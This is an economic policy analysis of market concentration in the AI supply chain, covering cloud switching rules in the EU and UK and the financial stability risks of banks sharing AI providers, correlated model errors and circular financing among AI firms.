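Data sharing and public datasets reduce the advantage of private data. If a leader has 100 units of data and its rival has 10, the ratio is 10. If both receive another 90 units of public data, the ratio falls to 1.9. If returns to data diminish, this is enough to bring the rival close to the leader. If ab is above 1, the lead starts to grow again from 1.9, so regulators would have to keep requiring new releases. Companies also could not publish some of the most valuable collections, such as private email, without violating their users' privacy.

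An application maker that downloads an open model pays none of the fixed cost of training it, which is $100 million or more, but still has to rent chips to run it. Gambacorta and Shreeti favour investment in open models, but making them available has not been enough to win customers. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, but many customers may prefer a better model or a supplier that runs it for them.

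Rules on fair access to cloud computing and models address providers' motive to disadvantage rivals, but fair access is hard to define. A regulator can check whether a provider charges everyone the same list price, but when chips are short, the regulator also has to judge who should get them first. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) proposes public cloud services, which would give customers an alternative and regulators a price to compare with those of private providers. A public provider would still need to buy its chips, most likely from Nvidia.

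Making computing cheaper does not always help consumers either. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a developer that supplies two competing application firms, each of which pays to adapt the model with its own data. Computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are relatively low. Policies that push down application prices help only when those costs are relatively high, because lower prices give the firms less reason to improve their products. Policies that make firms compete on quality help in every case. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that governments should review their measures as computing costs fall.

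Common technical standards would improve interoperability and reduce the amount of software customers must rewrite when they change suppliers. Limits on egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems, would also make switching cheaper. Such limits are easier to write into law than common standards, and the European Union has already enacted them.

### The law on leaving a cloud provider

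From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers for switching, including for moving data to another provider or to the customer's own servers. Until then, providers may recover the costs directly linked to the switch, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Customers will still pay for their own migration work, so the ban will change their decision only where the fee was the deciding factor.

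The ban also does less for customers who use two clouds at once. Article 34 of the Act still lets providers charge these customers for data transfers (Stevens, 2026, *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*), but only to recover their costs. The Dutch competition authority has drafted 52 pages of guidance on the rules, with a 28-question checklist for contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The European Commission has also published standard contract clauses, but they are voluntary.

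The Data Act does not cover UK customers. In July 2025 an inquiry at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that egress fees and technical barriers were harming competition in cloud services. It recommended that the CMA investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA impose rules of conduct on each company. The UK route is slower because designation must come first, but it could address conduct that a ban on switching charges does not cover.

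### Why regulation is hard

Gambacorta and Shreeti point out that the AI supply chain spans many markets, and that even within one country different authorities oversee them, sometimes with conflicting goals. For example, a competition authority may want Google to give rivals access to its data, while a privacy authority may not want the data shared.

Technology and contracts also change faster than the law. The EU adopted the Data Act in December 2023, and its ban on switching charges takes effect more than three years later. In that time Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement three times. A rule aimed at their original exclusivity might have taken effect after the exclusivity had ended, and failed to cover the purchase commitments that followed.

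International cooperation is harder still, because countries differ in their laws, geopolitical interests and willingness to regulate. A government that sees AI as a race has reason not to restrain its own leading firms. According to Policy Circle, the Trump administration has accepted much of the argument that excessive regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Chinese technology companies have lost a significant part of their market value since 2020, after Beijing tightened its rules on competition and data. These losses may make other governments more cautious about regulating.

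Many countries are building their own AI capacity to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Frost and colleagues note that each country that builds its own infrastructure repeats fixed costs that a shared system would incur only once. Brookings argues that democracies need compatible rules more than identical ones. For cloud switching, compatible rules could let a customer with offices in London and Paris move all its data on the same terms, which the EU and UK do not yet guarantee.

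## Risks to operations and financial stability, and what supervisors can do

Gambacorta and Shreeti see two dangers in financial firms' reliance on the same few AI suppliers. A failure at one supplier could stop many institutions at once, and institutions that use the same data and models could make the same mistakes. A third danger, which they do not develop in their brief and column, is that many AI companies borrow heavily and invest in one another, so one company's failure could cause losses at others and at their lenders.

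### When a shared provider fails

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Gambacorta (2026) lists such points in the AI supply chain among the sources of systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system.

Sharing a provider can make outages more dangerous even if the average number per bank stays the same. Suppose 100 banks each use a different provider, and each provider has a 1% chance of a day-long outage in any year. On average, one bank loses one day a year. If all 100 use the same provider, the average is the same, but all 100 stop together about once a century. A large provider may be more reliable than a small one. If its chance of an outage were 0.5%, the banks would lose half as many days on average, but each outage would still stop all 100 at the same time.

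An outage at AWS on 20 October 2025 had this effect on a smaller scale. By Amazon's account, a timing error in an automated system emptied the address record of a database service in northern Virginia, so software could not find the database and other AWS services that relied on it failed too. Engineers restored the record in about three hours, but some services did not recover until more than 14 hours after the first errors. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. The American payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also had problems.

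The outage shows that one fault can disrupt financial firms on two continents. It is much weaker evidence of a threat to financial stability, because most services returned within a day and no bank failed. A week-long outage, or one during a market panic when firms urgently needed to move cash, could do more damage.

The AWS fault was in ordinary cloud computing, and AI adds another supplier that can fail. The effect of a failure depends on what a bank uses the AI for. A clerk who can't get a contract summarised can read it instead, but a bank that relies on a model to check payments for fraud must either block payments or let them through unchecked.

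*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examined this dependence for the European Central Bank (ECB). It draws on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The study found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. If one bank uses a model for credit scores and another uses it for fraud checks, an outage at the model's developer affects both.

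About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, automation rose from 27% of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39% in August. Automation makes an outage more disruptive, because staff may no longer be doing the work themselves. An indicator of how much AI could help or harm individual companies showed that many were exposed, most of them in information technology and finance. These figures measure how far AI has spread, but not how many banks would have to stop work if a particular provider failed.

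A shared provider is also a more attractive target for attackers. For example, an attack that costs $5 million to prepare and earns $1 million from each bank it reaches would lose money against a single bank, but could earn $100 million against a provider that serves 100 banks. The provider can spend far more on security than any one of its customers, so sharing may still make a successful attack less likely, although it makes the damage worse if one succeeds.

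The Reserve Bank of Australia warned that advances in AI are also making sophisticated attacks on financial institutions cheaper and less dependent on expertise, according to Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026). If the cost of the attack in the example fell from $5 million to $500,000, even a single bank would be worth attacking. Cheaper attacks therefore threaten institutions with their own systems as well as those that share a provider.

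### When institutions make the same mistakes

Banks that use separate clouds can still get into trouble at the same time if their models make the same errors. Aldasoro, Gambacorta, Shreeti and colleagues made this argument in the BIS working paper *Intelligent financial system* (2024). Gambacorta and Shreeti repeat it in their brief, warning that reliance on the same data and models can cause herding, where institutions act alike, and procyclical behaviour, which makes booms and busts larger.

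The statistics of averages show why shared errors matter. As an illustration, suppose n models forecast losses on the same kind of loan. Each forecast has an error variance of v, a measure of how far it tends to miss, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two models. The variance of their average is

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging ten independent models (r = 0) gives an error variance of 0.10v, because most of their errors cancel out. With r = 0.8, the variance is 0.82v, so ten models are little better than one. Even 100 models only reduce it to 0.802v, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

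A market price resembles such an average because it combines the judgements of many buyers and sellers. One fund's excessive optimism offsets another's excessive caution when their errors are independent, but when funds use the same model, its error carries into the price.

When funds react similarly under stress, a fall in prices can trigger sales that lower prices further. Suppose bad news lowers a bond's price by 2%, and each 1% fall triggers sales that lower it by another 0.2%. The total fall is 2/(1 − 0.2), or 2.5%. If more funds respond to the same signal, so that each 1% fall triggers another 0.8%, the total is 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10%.

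There is little evidence that shared AI models cause herding in practice. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), and ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy. Banks that draft emails with the same model are unlikely to trade alike because of it. Lagarde added that AI agents, which pursue goals with little human direction, are starting to make more decisions themselves, for example about trading strategies, where herding would matter more.

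The closest historical evidence comes from August 2007, before today's AI, when several hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models suffered large losses in the same week. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a typical strategy of this kind and concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry and so pushed down the value of what similar funds held. The episode suggests that similar models can spread losses, but the funds had different suppliers and built much of their software themselves, so similar strategies can arise without a concentrated AI market.

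Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested AI programs in simulated situations where each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. A bank run has this structure, since withdrawing money makes more sense if everyone else is about to withdraw theirs. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward, coordinated closely but were prone to run-like behaviour. Large language models were less prone to it, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict.

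These results complicate the argument from shared models. Several institutions could use the same language model and still act differently. That would keep r low but make their actions harder for supervisors to anticipate. The experiments are simulations, and real funds also have risk limits and human managers. The evidence still fits the cautious wording of an earlier ECB study, *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which says that widespread adoption "may harbour the potential" for more herding.

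### When AI companies finance one another

Officials studying AI and finance were slow to consider what would happen if AI made less money than investors expected. Kerbl (2025) compared five official reports, one of them from the BIS, and found that none explored the question.

Financial stability has become a more pressing concern because AI companies are borrowing more. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected in *Financing the AI boom* that companies would fund less of their investment from operating cash flow and more with debt, including private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks). They judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI firms met high earnings expectations. By early September 2026, companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related bonds that year, twice the total for all of 2025, according to Morgan Stanley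 figures cited by Lee (2026) in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*.

Some of this debt is hard to see. A special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for one project, can borrow the money for a data centre and rent the building to a technology company. The loan may then stay off the technology company's balance sheet. Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex arrangements like this pay for a rising share of AI infrastructure.

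The BIS's annual report of June 2026 was more pessimistic than the January bulletin. It highlighted circular financing, such as when a chipmaker takes a stake in an AI developer that commits to buying its chips. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS found the terms of such deals often poorly disclosed and saw a risk that borrowers would pledge the same asset several times. If a company borrows $80 million from each of two lenders and pledges the same $100 million of chips to both, each lender believes it has enough collateral. If the company fails and the chips sell for $60 million, the lenders lose a combined $100 million.

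Long leases can also be riskier than they look. According to 张, of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the BIS pointed out that the big cloud providers increasingly lease data centres built by other companies, under contracts with exit clauses. If a builder borrows for 20 years and its tenant can leave after five, the builder and its lenders bear most of the risk that demand for AI computing will fall.

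In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin from October 2026, Zhang reports that 28.7% of AI firms' investment by value between 2021 and 2025 went to other AI firms, while 55.2% of the investment they received came from other AI firms. If both percentages cover the same deals by value, AI firms invested nearly twice as much in total as they received.

Most of this investment was not circular in the strict sense. According to Lee, the bulletin covers 972 investment links. In 16.1% of the investments between AI firms, the two sides also had a supply relationship. Those deals made up 46.4% of the value. Multiplying 46.4% by 55.2% suggests that about a quarter of the money AI firms received came from their own suppliers or customers.

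Lee describes how SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, sent $10 billion to OpenAI in October 2026 after raising the money by selling bonds. OpenAI uses such funds to rent data centres, including from a SoftBank affiliate, and to buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. If OpenAI could not pay, SoftBank could lose its investment and its affiliate's rent, and would still have to repay its bondholders. Nvidia could lose a customer and the value of its OpenAI shares, and could have to pay whatever it owed under the guarantee.

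The accounts can make such a deal look safer than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect swapped $3 billion of chips for $10 billion of shares, and it also reports $10 billion of sales. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has to write off the shares and loses any future sales it expected from the developer. Investors who valued the chipmaker expecting those sales to continue could lose much more than the $3 billion the chips cost.

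A supplier that invests in an AI developer it sells to may understand the developer's prospects better than a bank does. The arrangement is sound if the developer's users eventually pay enough to cover its costs, but outsiders have difficulty telling whether they will. In the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

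Competition can add to these risks. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI investment as a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each firm's spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning, but the firm ignores that effect, so together the firms invest more than the technology is worth to society.

A standard contest model, simpler than the one in the paper, illustrates the effect. Suppose firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal firms would each spend $25 billion, or $50 billion together. Five would each spend $16 billion, or $80 billion together. Spending is less concentrated with five firms (an HHI of 2,000 instead of 5,000), so a regulator who looked only at market shares would conclude that risk had fallen, even though $30 billion more would be at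 risk if the expected revenue did not appear.

How far an AI bust would spread depends on who holds the debt and shares. The BIS's annual report compared the potential damage to credit markets with that of 2008, and Constantin (2026) put the comparison in the headline of *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*. According to 张, the BIS was describing a general repricing of risk, which higher interest rates could also set off. The comparison is about how severe the damage could be, not how likely it is.

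The ECB found that euro area banks did not have material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, though they could suffer through their links to investment funds and other non-banks. It also judged that banks had enough capital and cash to absorb shocks. Non-banks have weaker protection, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). A wider crisis would therefore most likely spread through funds that lose money on AI and then cannot repay banks or have to sell other assets. Special purpose vehicles can hide exposures, as the Reserve Bank of Australia also warned, so nobody can yet estimate those losses with much confidence.

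### What supervisors can see and do

Gambacorta and Shreeti call regular monitoring of market dynamics "crucial" but give little detail about what to monitor. Supervisors could not tell from market shares alone which banks depend on a provider, whether the banks' models make the same errors, or who has lent money to a data centre.

The EU has gone furthest in tracking dependence on providers. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to decide which providers are critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, data centre operators such as Equinix, and software and consulting firms such as SAP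 and Accenture.

The authorities can inspect these companies, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that withholds information, but not one that rejects a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend their use of the provider. That threat may not be very credible against a large cloud provider, because suspending its services could cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

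The 19 companies designated under DORA included no chipmaker and no specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA therefore initially covered the cloud layer well but the model layer much less. When a bank uses a model through a designated cloud provider, supervisors can examine how the provider delivers the model, but they have less access to the company that trained it.

The UK's regime for critical third parties, which took effect in January 2025, lets regulators directly oversee providers whose disruption could affect many financial institutions, but only after the Treasury has designated them. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any, even though the AWS outage had affected British banks three months earlier. Raconteur reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group that includes financial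 firms, attributed provider concentration to underlying characteristics of AI. If the group is right, financial firms will continue to depend on a few providers, which makes the delay in designating them harder to defend.

Using several providers can protect a bank against an outage at one of them, as long as they do not share a weak point. Suppose each of two clouds is down on 0.1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on one day in a million. If both clouds offer the bank the same model, and the model itself is unavailable on 0.05% of days, the bank loses its AI service on about 501 days in a million. The second cloud still protects the bank when only one cloud fails, but not when the model fails. For example, a bank that runs Claude on both AWS and Google Cloud could lose service on both if a new version of Claude has a fault.

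If Nvidia stopped deliveries, chips already in data centres would keep working, so banks would not lose their services overnight, but their cloud providers would have trouble expanding or replacing broken equipment. A security flaw in the chips or their software could affect several clouds at once. Using a second cloud provider costs money because the bank has to maintain software for both and practise switching between them. For a tool that summarises documents, a manual fallback may be cheaper.

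Using different models reduces the risk of shared errors only if the models make different errors. Two developers that train on much of the same public text may produce models with a high r. Supervisors could estimate r, which a register of contracts cannot show, by giving banks' models the same set of past loan applications and comparing their mistakes.

In a study for the ECB, Weistroffer proposes collecting better data on how firms use AI, overseeing critical providers more closely, and adapting market safeguards and supervisors' skills to the new risks. EconoTimes does not report any thresholds or deadlines. Better data should come first, because supervisors cannot judge whether a shared error would matter unless they know which institutions use the same model for lending or trading.

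Neither DORA nor the UK regime deals with the financing of AI companies. A cloud provider can have excellent backup systems and still owe more than it can repay. To estimate the losses from an AI bust, supervisors would need to know who has lent to each special purpose vehicle, who has guaranteed its debts and whether several lenders have a claim on the same chips.
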